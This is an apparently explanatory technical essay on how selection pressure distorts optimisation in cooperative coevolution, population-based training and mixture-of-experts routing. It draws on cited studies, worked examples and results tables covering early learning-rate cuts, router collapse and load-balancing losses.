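- *Biased scores.* Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003), in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, pushed each component's score toward what it would earn with its ideal partner. This gave better results in some of the problem domains they examined. In a later study, *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, the same researchers found that a bias fixed in advance was quite sensitive to the properties of the problem.
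- *A hall of fame.* Colby and Tumer stored strong past partners to approximate the ideal ones, so a good component could meet a partner that had become rare. They combined this with difference evaluation, which scores a component by its contribution.
- *Lenience.* Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, studied agents that learn at the same time. A lenient agent initially ignores many of its low rewards, because they may come from a partner that has not yet learned its role.

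Bull and Liu instead removed the partnering step. They treat cooperative coevolution as a form of global crossover, an old method in which one offspring can take components from many parents across the population. Selection acts on complete solutions, so no component needs a separate score with sampled partners. On standard test problems, their versions improved on the most widely used form of cooperative coevolution.

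### Can one island harm the rest?

*Island models*, like the one in Ishibashi and colleagues' search, keep subpopulations mostly separate so that one early success can't take over everywhere at once. Because the islands are separate groups, one might in principle gain resources at the expense of the whole search.

No published study appears to show an island gaining resources and making the overall result worse. The usual design makes this unlikely because each island has a fixed size and a fixed amount of computing time, so a successful island can't grow. All the islands also use the same fitness score, and a migrant spreads on a new island only if it does well there. Even the exploits that Ishibashi and colleagues found caused no clear loss in the best valid results.

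Moving candidates between islands too early could still cause harm through short-sighted selection. Suppose one island improved quickly but is about to stall, and one of its candidates moves to a slower, more promising island with 50 places. If the migrant leaves twice as many copies per round as its rivals, its descendants outnumber the others after six rounds, and the slower route to a better result may disappear.

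The risk should be greater in designs that restart weak islands with copies from strong ones, since a leading island can then take over the computing time of others. A designer could test this by running the same islands from the same starting populations, with and without restarts. The test would support the concern only if restarts both let the early leader's descendants take over more islands and made the best final score worse. FIRE PBT, a form of population-based training covered in the next section, guards against early takeover by giving its subpopulations separate fitness functions.

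## Does population-based training sacrifice final performance for quick gains?

Population-based training can sacrifice final performance when it compares training runs too early. The islands in the previous section keep a fixed amount of computing time, but here a high-scoring run takes over the time of a low-scoring one. In the method of Jaderberg and colleagues, each run trains with its own settings. At intervals, a low-scoring run copies the weights and settings of a high-scoring one, then randomly adjusts those settings or draws new ones from the original range, and continues training. The score is the metric the designer cares about, such as accuracy on validation data, which the runs do not train on. One version of the method ranks the whole population. In another, each run is compared with a randomly chosen run and copies it only if a statistical test on the last ten scores of each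 supports the difference.

At the end, the designer keeps the network with the highest score. The runs train in parallel, so the procedure takes about as long as training one network. It also lets settings change during training, which a search over fixed settings can't do. In an English-to-German translation experiment with 32 runs, the learning rate followed a schedule much like one experts tuned by hand. The test score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 22.30 to 22.65, so quick gains do not always lead to a worse final result.

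### One surviving ancestor

Jaderberg and colleagues also traced the family trees of runs trained to generate images and runs trained to play Atari games. In each case, all the final networks descended from a single initial network. They attribute this partly to greedy copying. A losing run copies just one other run, so the number of surviving founders can fall but never rise. But several large branches survived for a long time before one took over.

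A single ancestor does not show that the wrong founder won, because we would expect about the same result if all the founders were equally good. The image experiment had 45 runs and about 200 rounds of comparison. If the scores had been random, and the lowest nine runs had copied the highest nine in each round, one founder would have taken over after roughly 150 rounds on average.

Losing founders narrows the search, which matters most in small populations. With 10 runs, population-based training did worse than random search on two of four Atari games, but with 80 runs it did better on all four.

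### Why an early cut in the learning rate wins

A high learning rate makes large updates, so a network learns quickly, but its weights keep overshooting good values. Lowering the rate immediately removes most of this overshooting but slows all further learning.

In this invented example, two runs start from the same weights, each with 40 percentage points of error from what it hasn't learned yet. Run A keeps a high learning rate and removes 10% of its unlearned error per round, but jitter adds 10 points. Run B cuts its learning rate to a tenth, so it removes only 1% of its unlearned error per round, and jitter adds 1 point.

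| After round | Error of run A (high rate) | Error of run B (low rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 39.8% |
| 10 | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| 20 | 14.9% | 33.7% |

If the algorithm compares the runs after round 1, B wins and overwrites A. Left alone, A would have finished with less than half of B's error, and cutting A's rate for the last round would have reduced its error to 6.3%. Random changes to the settings are unlikely to restore the high rate, because B's rate would need 13 increases by a factor of 1.2 to reach A's, and each increase adds more error from jitter than it removes in the next round.

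A longer gap between comparisons helps. With a gap of ten rounds, the high rate wins the first comparison and the low rate wins the second, which gives a final error of 13.6%. This is still about twice the error of the best schedule, because the algorithm can't cut the rate at the right moment.

The same bias appears without any copying between runs. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and Liao, 2018) studied methods that tune the learning rate by looking a limited number of training steps ahead. Even at 100 steps, these methods chose rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

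Selection can find the best setting if the weights have enough time to settle. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) model a very large population in which the weights reach a stable distribution between selections. Each setting's fitness is its average score over that distribution. They prove that if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting moves toward it at an exponential rate.

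In the example, once the weights settled, run A would have an error of 10% and run B 1%, so the low rate would be the better choice. But B overtakes A again only after about 150 rounds, and training stops after 20. The proof therefore does not help a designer with a limited budget, who needs a good schedule rather than the best setting for unlimited training.

### The cost on ImageNet

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* measured how much final accuracy population-based training loses on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 50 workers per experiment, and repeated each experiment five times. Only the learning rate could change. They selected runs by accuracy on 10,000 images held out from the training set. For each method, they then trained a new network on the full training set with the learning-rate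 schedule the method had found.

| Method | Best validation accuracy | Test accuracy of the same network | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | 75.8% | 70.9% | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 80.6% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned schedule | 80.5% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

Ordinary population-based training cut the learning rate almost from the start and lost about five points. The hand-tuned schedule had an advantage because people had already worked out its shape, so the 50 workers only had to try different overall levels. FIRE PBT is the fairer comparison because it had the same number of workers and, like ordinary population-based training, had to find the shape.

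The first two columns help to identify the cause, because they show that ordinary population-based training scored badly on both the validation images and the test. The gap between the two scores was about 4.9 points, compared with 4.5 for the hand-tuned schedule. If runs had won by exploiting quirks of the validation images, the method should have scored well on those images and badly on the test. Instead, by the end of training, the early winners did badly even on the metric that had selected them.

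### Scoring how fast a run improves

FIRE PBT divides most of its workers into a chain of subpopulations. The last is greedy and selects runs by current accuracy. The earlier ones, called parents, select runs whose weights improve quickly when training continues under the settings of the next subpopulation. Separate workers called evaluators measure this:

1. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent run and the settings of the best run in the next subpopulation.
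2. It trains with this combination and records how accuracy changes.
3. The algorithm compares the curves of different parents from the point where they reach a similar accuracy. The parent whose curve then climbs higher gets the better score.
4. If the evaluator is clearly improving faster than the run whose settings it borrowed, that run takes over the evaluator's weights.

In the example, an evaluator could uncover the progress that jitter had hidden in run A by taking its weights after round 1 and training them for one round at B's low rate. A's error would fall to 36.6%, while B's would be 40.2%.

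The method assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will finish better. It also assumes that improvement slows over time when the settings stay fixed. The algorithm uses this second assumption when one network's accuracy curve lies entirely above another's, leaving no shared accuracy at which to compare them.

The second assumption is doubtful for agents that learn by trial and error, which may make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Still, FIRE PBT learned faster and performed better at the end than both ordinary population-based training and random search on two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid. This evidence is more limited than the ImageNet result, with three experiments per method. FIRE PBT also delayed each evaluation by at least a billion steps, and such delays were chosen by checking how long the next subpopulation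 took to settle on its settings.

### Comparing runs over several time scales

Doulazmi and colleagues consider the first assumption quite strong and argue that the best guide to long-term performance is long-term performance itself. Their Multiple-Frequencies PBT divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which make selections every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. An agent that improves slowly at first therefore has 50 times as long to catch up before selection in the last group as in the first.

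Within each group, the worst quarter copies the best quarter, as usual. The third quarter can also copy better agents from other groups. An agent that copies from a slower group takes both the weights and the settings. An agent that copies from a faster group takes only the weights and combines them with the settings of the best agent in its own group. Slow groups can therefore benefit from a fast group's quick success without copying a learning rate that the fast group cut too early.

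The researchers tuned the learning rate and a setting that controls exploration on five simulated robot tasks. They repeated each experiment seven times and averaged the middle half of the results. Ordinary population-based training made its selections every million steps.

| Task | Ordinary PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million | Ordinary PBT, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 1 billion |
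|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

The clearest case is Walker2D, where ordinary population-based training led random search by about 500 points after 50 million steps. It gained only 48 points over the next 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. A designer who had to stop at 50 million steps would have lost nothing by using population-based training, so whether selection sacrifices final performance depends on when training ends.

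Doulazmi and colleagues then ran ordinary population-based training with each of the four gaps separately. The metric stayed the same, so any difference came from timing. Longer gaps generally gave better final results, and most of them beat random search. But the best gap was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, so a designer can't choose one in advance for every task. Multiple-Frequencies PBT roughly matched or beat the best single gap and usually learned faster.

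Early cuts in the learning rate are only part of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers fixed all the settings and let the agents copy only weights. Ordinary population-based training still fell behind independent runs on some tasks, so repeated copying had removed useful variety. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights alone beat independent runs, but the advantage disappeared when the settings could also change, because early cuts in the settings cancelled the benefit of the good weights that selection had found.

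Multiple-Frequencies PBT does not establish which remedy is best, because Doulazmi and colleagues could not compare their method with FIRE PBT, which has no public code. They also found that 32 agents did much better than 16, and a designer with only eight runs can't divide them into four useful groups.

### Newer versions

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) presents a version of population-based training designed for a budget of eight full training runs. It begins with short gaps between comparisons and restarts with a longer gap when improvement stalls. Half the population keeps shrunken copies of the best weights with random noise added, and the other half starts from new random weights. On average over eight tasks, it matched or beat random search and five earlier versions.

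*Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* used the opposite schedule, starting with long gaps and then shortening them, which helped a hopping robot. Chebykin and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that no version of population-based training consistently beats the others, partly because the length of the gap affects the results so much. Researchers agree that timing matters but have no general rule for setting it.

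In *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bai and Cheng (2024) try to protect what they call late bloomers, agents that would do better with more time. Their method pairs agents at random instead of copying only from the top of the population. It beat ordinary population-based training on a range of tasks. But the weaker agent in a pair still takes the other's weights, so a late bloomer survives only if it isn't paired with a stronger agent before it improves.

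In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used the newest version to train eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, rewarding correct answers. Their algorithm deletes runs less readily than earlier versions did. A run in the bottom quarter copies a better one only if it is far behind the leader. If the gap is moderate, the algorithm changes the run's settings but keeps its weights.

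The table shows accuracy on test puzzles not used for selection, averaged over the last fifth of training. The best run is the one with the highest validation score.

| Method | Good starting settings, average run | Good settings, best run | Poor starting settings, average run | Poor settings, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying, but no changes to settings | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
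| Copying and changes to settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With good starting settings, selection raised the average by about two points but hardly changed the best run, which is the only one most designers would keep. With poor settings, the independent runs improved at first but then got much worse, while selection rescued the whole population. Neither case shows a loss of final performance. In the run with good settings, the learning rate rose early before it fell, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet.

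However, the independent runs in Xu and colleagues' main comparison kept their learning rate constant throughout. On ImageNet, population-based training lost to a schedule that kept the rate high and cut it late. The comparison therefore shows that selection can beat fixed settings, but not whether a well-timed cut would have done better.

### Can a run change how it is scored?

In all these systems, the designer's own metric determines which runs survive. The failures on ImageNet and the robot tasks are consistent with selection for short-term gains followed by a loss of variety. To exploit the rules, a run would have to gain copies by influencing its score without getting better at the task. No published case appears to show this clearly, but it was possible in two systems.

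In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot hands to move objects to a target. To make the task easier at first, they accepted any position within 7.5 cm. Each time a run succeeded more than three times in a row, the system tightened its tolerance by a tenth, down to 1 cm in the most precise tasks. A weak run with a loose tolerance could therefore record more successes than a skilled run with a tight one. Selecting by the number of successes would have favoured runs that stayed just below the threshold for tightening. Petrenko and colleagues saw that these scores were not comparable and used a different objective for selection.

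The second opportunity arose in Xu and colleagues' language models. Each run had its own evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words during a test. Training always used a temperature of 1, so this setting could change a run's score without affecting what the model learned. In the experiment with poor starting settings, the typical evaluation temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.057. This is weak evidence that selection favoured lower temperatures, because a single random change could be that large.

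A better temperature is also a real improvement if the designer uses the finished model at that temperature, as was done for the test scores. But a run that copies another takes all its weights and only about half of its settings, so weights that scored well because of a lucky temperature could spread without it and replace better ones. Rescoring all the runs at one temperature would show whether this changed which ones survived.

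Xu and colleagues did remove another unfair advantage. Runs progress at different speeds, so comparing their latest versions favours those that have used more computing time. Their algorithm compares each run with the versions the other runs had reached after the same amount of running time. They also fixed the puzzles before training, because a model could earn about half the score on one type by always answering that there was no solution. That flaw was in the designer's measure, so it would have misdirected training in independent runs as well.

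## Why do routers overuse a few experts, and have those experts earned it?

When a run loses a comparison in population-based training, a copy of a better run replaces it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a losing expert stays in place, but the router sends it few tokens, so it learns little from then on. The imbalance can be large even in models with a rule meant to even out the loads. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) cites the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which the busiest expert in one layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times later. In the median layer, the figure stayed near 1.2.

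### How a layer chooses its experts

A token enters a mixture-of-experts layer as a list of numbers, x, called its hidden state. In the form of the layer that Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) analyse in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, the computation has four steps:

1. The router gives each expert i a score, zᵢ = rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is the row of router weights that belongs to that expert.
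2. The router selects the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T.
3. A softmax turns the selected scores into weights that add up to 1, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with the sum taken over T. Every expert outside T has a weight of 0.
4. The output of the layer is y = Σᵢ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, their weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0.

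Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to a selected expert's score is then pᵢ g · (Eᵢ(x) − y). Training raises the score if moving y toward that expert's output would lower the loss, so an expert's score rises when its output is better for the token than the weighted average of the selected experts' outputs.

An unselected expert has a weight of 0, so a small change to the expert or to its router row does not affect y. Both therefore get zero gradient from the task loss on that token. The loss contains no information about whether the unselected expert would have done better.

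Other models apply the softmax to all the scores and then pick the top k, as *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes. An unselected expert still gets no gradient, but its router row now gets a small one because its score appears in the softmax denominator. That gradient is −pⱼ g · y, which depends on the selected experts' output and not on Eⱼ(x), so training can lower an expert's score without any evidence about that expert.

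*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* shows that an expert's average gradient over many tokens equals its chance of selection times its average gradient when selected. An expert that the router picks for 20% of tokens gets 20 times as many updates as one it picks for 1%.

### How a small lead grows

Chance alone can make a router favor one expert over the others. *Robust Experts* (2025) points out that random starting weights and random batches of data give experts different importance before the first update.

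Suppose two equally good experts each start with a loss of 1, and chance gives one of them 55% of the tokens. At each step, we multiply each expert's loss by 1 minus half its share, so that more tokens mean faster learning. We then add twice the gap between the losses to the leader's log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), so that the better expert gets more tokens. After one step, the losses are 0.725 and 0.775. The gap of 0.05 raises the leader's log-odds from 0.20 to 0.30, which increases its share to 57%.

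| Step | Leader's share | Leader's loss | Other expert's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

If we swap the starting shares, the other expert wins by the same margin. If both start at exactly 50%, neither ever leads.

Concentration does no harm in this toy model. After eight steps, the average token has a loss of about 0.04, compared with 0.10 under an even split, because one expert that sees nearly every token learns faster than two that divide them. Collapse does harm a real model, because tokens differ and a single expert of limited size can't handle all of them as well as several specialists could.

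The toy model also makes the last stage of the takeover too fast. Under a softmax, the gradient on the log-odds contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the leader's share. This factor falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.04 when the leader's share is 96%, which slows both the leader's final gains and any recovery by the other expert. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) proves that with two experts, if the one with the smaller share has a steady advantage, its recovery time grows in inverse proportion to that share. A recovery from 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as long as one from 1%.

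They also prove that concentration need not be permanent, since in their model, where all the experts learn the same target, no expert's share falls to zero in the long run. As the error shrinks, so does the pressure on the shares. But if the experts learn slowly, the shares can stay concentrated for a long time. Their equations also give every expert some weight, whereas with the top-k choice above, an expert outside the top k gets none and can return only if the hidden states or the other experts' scores change.

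*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) models load imbalance between two experts with one equation. In this model, positive feedback alone causes an abrupt jump to an uneven load. It also causes hysteresis, so weakening the feedback to a level where the load was once even may not make it even again.

Feedback can also pass through the rest of the network. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) analyses two experts whose router takes a hidden state from an earlier layer as its input. Training can reshape this hidden state to favour the expert that is already ahead, which extends its lead. Routing on the raw input instead removes that loop. But the router would still send everything to one expert if that expert were better on every input, so concentrated routing does not prove that the favoured expert got ahead by luck.

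### Uneven loads before any learning

The router can overload a few experts before any of them has learned more than the others. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied routers with random weights in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*. When different tokens have nearly the same hidden states, the router gives them nearly the same expert scores and selects the same experts for all of them.

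To see why, we can split each score into rᵢ · c + rᵢ · (x − c), where c is the average hidden state. For each expert, the first term is the same for every token. Suppose it gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the second term changes each score by at most 0.4, the first expert ranks highest for every token. If the second term can change scores by as much as 3, different tokens can have different top experts.

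Hidden states tend to become more alike as a network gets deeper. Wang and colleagues argue that scaling down each layer's contribution by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, keeps them more varied and so spreads the load across experts at the start of training. They also found that Muon, a newer procedure for turning gradients into weight updates, kept loads more even than AdamW, the usual one. Hernanz notes that those training runs used one random seed and that Muon did not help the first layer without the depth scaling.

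In Hernanz's own models, Muon spread tokens less evenly than AdamW across the experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer. Each layer had 32 experts and selected four per token, so the busiest expert could receive at most eight times its fair share. All the main runs had a balancing rule that adjusts a bias on each expert's score. Early in training, the busiest expert in that first layer averaged 4.1 times its fair share under Muon and 1.1 times under AdamW. Without the balancing rule, Muon's figure was 7.7 to 7.9, so one expert processed almost every token.

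The hidden states entering this router pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. Hernanz then repeated the first 3,000 steps, this time subtracting the batch average from the router's input but not from the experts' inputs. The overload fell to between 1.11 and 1.16, and the loss changed by at most 0.0012. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the overload.

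Hernanz had expected Muon to weaken the feedback loop, because Muon updates an expert's weights by about the same amount however many tokens the expert receives. The correlation between an expert's tokens and the size of its update did fall, from 0.38 to 0.02, yet the first layer became harder to balance. A large overload can therefore occur without unequal update sizes. There may be another feedback loop in the router, where each row learns only from the tokens sent to its own expert, but Hernanz did not test this.

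### Why a preference lasts

Ahrac and colleagues explain how the router's preference and the expert's ability grow together. When the router sends a token with hidden state x to an expert, the gradients on the expert's router row and on its input weights are multiples of x. If training adds x to both, a similar token later gets a higher router score and a stronger response inside the expert.

They compared these two quantities in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Higher router scores went with stronger responses in all three models. In OLMoE, they also removed the part of each expert's input that lay along its router row and kept the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the typical increase from removing other directions that the expert's weights respond to. The router's scores therefore reflect information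 that the experts use.

This coupling can preserve a lucky lead, but it can also produce useful specialists. An expert that receives Finnish text gets better at Finnish, and its router row comes to match Finnish tokens more closely. Ahrac and colleagues built a router that relies on the coupling alone. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each token goes to the experts with the most similar averages. After training on 50 billion tokens, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 3.7% more tokens than an equal share, compared with 8.4% for a learned router. Both routers used the same kind of balancing bias, so the test does not show that coupled updates would stay balanced without one. The running-average router's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.6% higher than the learned router's.

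### Experts that get tokens but do nothing

Experts can contribute almost nothing even when the router spreads tokens evenly among them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 60 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. In the lower layers, the experts' weights grew and then shrank, sometimes to less than a tenth of their starting size, while the training loss and load figures looked normal. When the researchers switched off every routed expert in an affected layer, the model performed almost as well as before.

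Part of the cause was AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The gradients in these layers were so small that ε made up most of the divisor. For example, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ gives 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.09, so the update is only about 9% of its normal size. Weight decay still shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

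Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² or switching to Muon stopped the weights from shrinking, but scores on other tasks did not improve correspondingly. Jin and colleagues concluded that the experts had never become useful. The layers above learn not to rely on them, which weakens the gradient that could have made them useful. This feedback loop resembles the one between two experts, but here a whole layer falls behind other layers.

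Their remedy was to add an extra loss to the first mixture-of-experts layer, which required its output to predict the next token directly so that later layers could not compensate for it. In a model with 180 billion parameters, they used this loss for only the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse and raised scores on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. The benefit lasted through the 131,000 steps after they removed the loss, which supports their view that the first few thousand steps decide whether a layer's experts become useful. They also found that later recovery was difficult, so the method is better at preventing dead experts than at reviving them.

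Token counts can't reveal this problem. Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish domination by a few experts from redundancy, in which many experts receive equal loads but remain interchangeable. In their models trained with AdamW, later layers were more prone to domination and early layers to redundancy. They recommend measuring each expert's total weight in the output as well as its token count. Suppose two experts process the same 100 tokens, one with a weight of 0.9 on each and the other with 0.1. Neither is overloaded by token count, but their total weights are 90 and 10, so the first expert's total is 80% above the average.

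Even an expert's total weight does not show what it has learned. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that in text classification tests, balancing losses evened out the load across experts but barely changed how much each expert's training signal came from a single task.

### Do busy experts matter more?

If busy experts receive more tokens because they are more useful, removing one should hurt the model's performance more than removing an idle expert. *PRIME* (2026) reports that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were almost unused on a sample of text, so there are many idle experts to test.

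*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* gives results for removing the least-used experts from two models. The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems. The last row shows the scores when all the experts are kept but half as many are selected for each token.

| Change | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 79.7% |
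| Remove the least-used quarter of experts | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| Remove the least-used half of experts | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Select half as many experts per token | 70.3% | 71.6% |

Removing the least-used quarter of the experts did more damage than halving the number of experts per token, even though that quarter handles less than a quarter of the traffic. The rarely used experts therefore did work that the busy ones could not take over. The table does not show that they mattered more than busy experts, because it has no comparison with removing experts at random. The DeepSeek figures may also be unreliable, since selecting five experts per token instead of six lowered the score on one set of problems from 82.6% to 57.9%, a suspiciously large drop for such a small change.

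A single expert's importance can far exceed its share of tokens. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Sparsely-Activated Large Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) found that one rarely used expert in LLaMA-MoE was among those whose removal changed the output most. The tokens routed to it had exceptionally high attention scores, so they strongly influenced the rest of the text. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found a very small number of experts whose removal makes performance collapse.

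*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) ranked experts by their contribution to arithmetic. Removing the 70 lowest-ranking experts, about 27% of the total, reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranking expert reduced it about as much. Removing only the lowest-ranking expert raised accuracy slightly, so the router had been sending tokens to an expert that made the answers worse.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) make the most direct comparison of experts' use and contribution in *From Observation to Intervention*. They tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite at five layers each. For each of 200 tokens, they ranked the active experts by how often the router used them across a large body of text. They removed the highest-ranking expert for that token, then the lowest-ranking one instead, and compared the increases in loss. They repeated the test, ranking experts by average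 router weight, by the average size of their output and by how much that size varied.

The higher-ranking expert did not reliably matter more in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and measure, and all the differences were smaller than 0.23 standard deviations. The router's weight for the particular token was a better guide to which expert mattered more, but only in the last layer of OLMoE.

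The test suggests that a token benefits about as much from its rarely used experts as from its busy ones. Busy experts may still contribute more in total. If every use helped equally, an expert with ten times as many tokens would contribute ten times as much, but the test would find no difference. Measuring the total would require removing an expert for all tokens.

Redundancy among experts explains part of the mismatch. Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of the eight active experts from one OLMoE layer at a time. In the five layers they tested from the first ten, the average loss rose by less than 0.083. In the last layer, it rose by 0.155 after they removed two experts and by 0.431 after they removed seven. When almost any expert in a layer is dispensable, how often the router uses an expert can't predict much about the effect of removing it. Pruning a quarter of the experts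 in every layer is a harsher test, because it can remove an expert along with the others that would have compensated for its loss.

The choice of text also matters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that unrelated prompts can activate nearly the same experts in deep layers, although the experts left out still matter once the model starts writing its answer. Lasy and colleagues found that, in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, the 20 text features that best predicted an expert's selection fell into about 11 unrelated groups. A sample of text on one subject could therefore easily miss most of what an expert does.

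Some pruning methods now rely less on how often an expert is used. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes an older method that keeps the experts that receive the most tokens, and a newer one, REAP, that scores an expert by its router weight and the size of its output. REAP averages these only over the tokens routed to the expert, so it can keep an expert that receives few tokens but has a large effect on each.

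### Luck or exploitation?

Router collapse looks much more like a feedback loop, in which heavily used experts get used even more, than like rule exploitation. EURISKO's H59 gained Worth by adding its name to a list, without improving any conjecture. An expert has no similar shortcut, because the task loss does not reward it for receiving tokens. Its score on a token rises only if its output helps more than the selected experts' outputs do on average.

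The rule's weakness is that it compares only the experts the router has already selected, and only on their current performance. A leading expert can keep its tokens because another expert that would have become better never gets the training. Collapse is therefore also partly a result of short-sighted selection, like the early cut in the learning rate in population-based training.

The overload in Hernanz's first layer comes closer to exploitation. Some experts received several times their fair share of tokens because their router rows happened to match what all the tokens had in common. Removing this advantage left the loss almost unchanged, so these experts had not contributed in proportion to their extra tokens. But nothing suggests that training favoured the match because it attracted tokens, and Hernanz found no clear harm to the model's accuracy. If each expert ran on its own device,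 the overload would slow the model, since the other devices would have to wait for the busiest one.

Pruning a finished model can't show whether a heavily used expert was the right one to favor. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would swap the router rows of an early leader and a rarely used expert after the first few hundred steps, then finish training with and without the swap. A lower final loss with the swap would mean the original router had favored the wrong expert.

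## Do load-balancing rules pull routers away from the task?

The usual guard against router collapse is the load-balancing loss. For a layer with N experts that sends each token to one of them, this penalty is

L = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the router's probability for expert i, averaged over all the tokens in the batch. With perfect balance, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N and L is 1. If a router sends every token to the first of two experts with a probability of 0.9, L is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8.

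A tiny change in the router usually leaves the token counts unchanged, so the counts provide no gradient. As *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, training treats fᵢ as a fixed number and adjusts only Pᵢ. Each unit of probability given to expert i adds Nfᵢ to the penalty, so training moves probability from busy experts to idle ones.

The load-balancing loss has two purposes, which *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls effectiveness and efficiency. It stops a few experts from getting all the training, and it keeps the hardware evenly busy. They require different kinds of balance. An expert can learn well if it gets enough tokens over thousands of steps, but a device sits idle whenever the current batch is uneven.

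Designers control the strength of the penalty with a weight, often 0.01 or less. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) warns that the penalty has little effect if the weight is too low and can harm the main task if it is too high.

### A low loss without balance

The loss can be lower for an uneven load than for an even one. Suppose a layer has two experts and the batch contains two kinds of token:

| Share of tokens | Probability for expert 1 | Probability for expert 2 | Chosen expert |
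|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2 |

The average probability is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.31 for expert 1 and 0.69 for expert 2. The loss is 2 × (0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.69) = 0.924, which is lower than the 1.0 for perfect balance, even though expert 1 gets 50% more tokens than expert 2.

We can see why by rewriting the loss as

L = 1 + N Σᵢ (fᵢ − 1/N)(Pᵢ − 1/N)

The sum is negative when the experts that receive more tokens tend to have lower average probabilities. This happens if the router chooses a busy expert by narrow margins and a less busy one by wide margins. With two experts, L can fall almost to 0.875, when the router gives expert 1 a probability just above 0.5 for 75% of tokens and expert 2 a probability near 1 for the rest. If expert 1's probability is just above 0.5 for every token, L is about 1.0, the same as for perfect balance.

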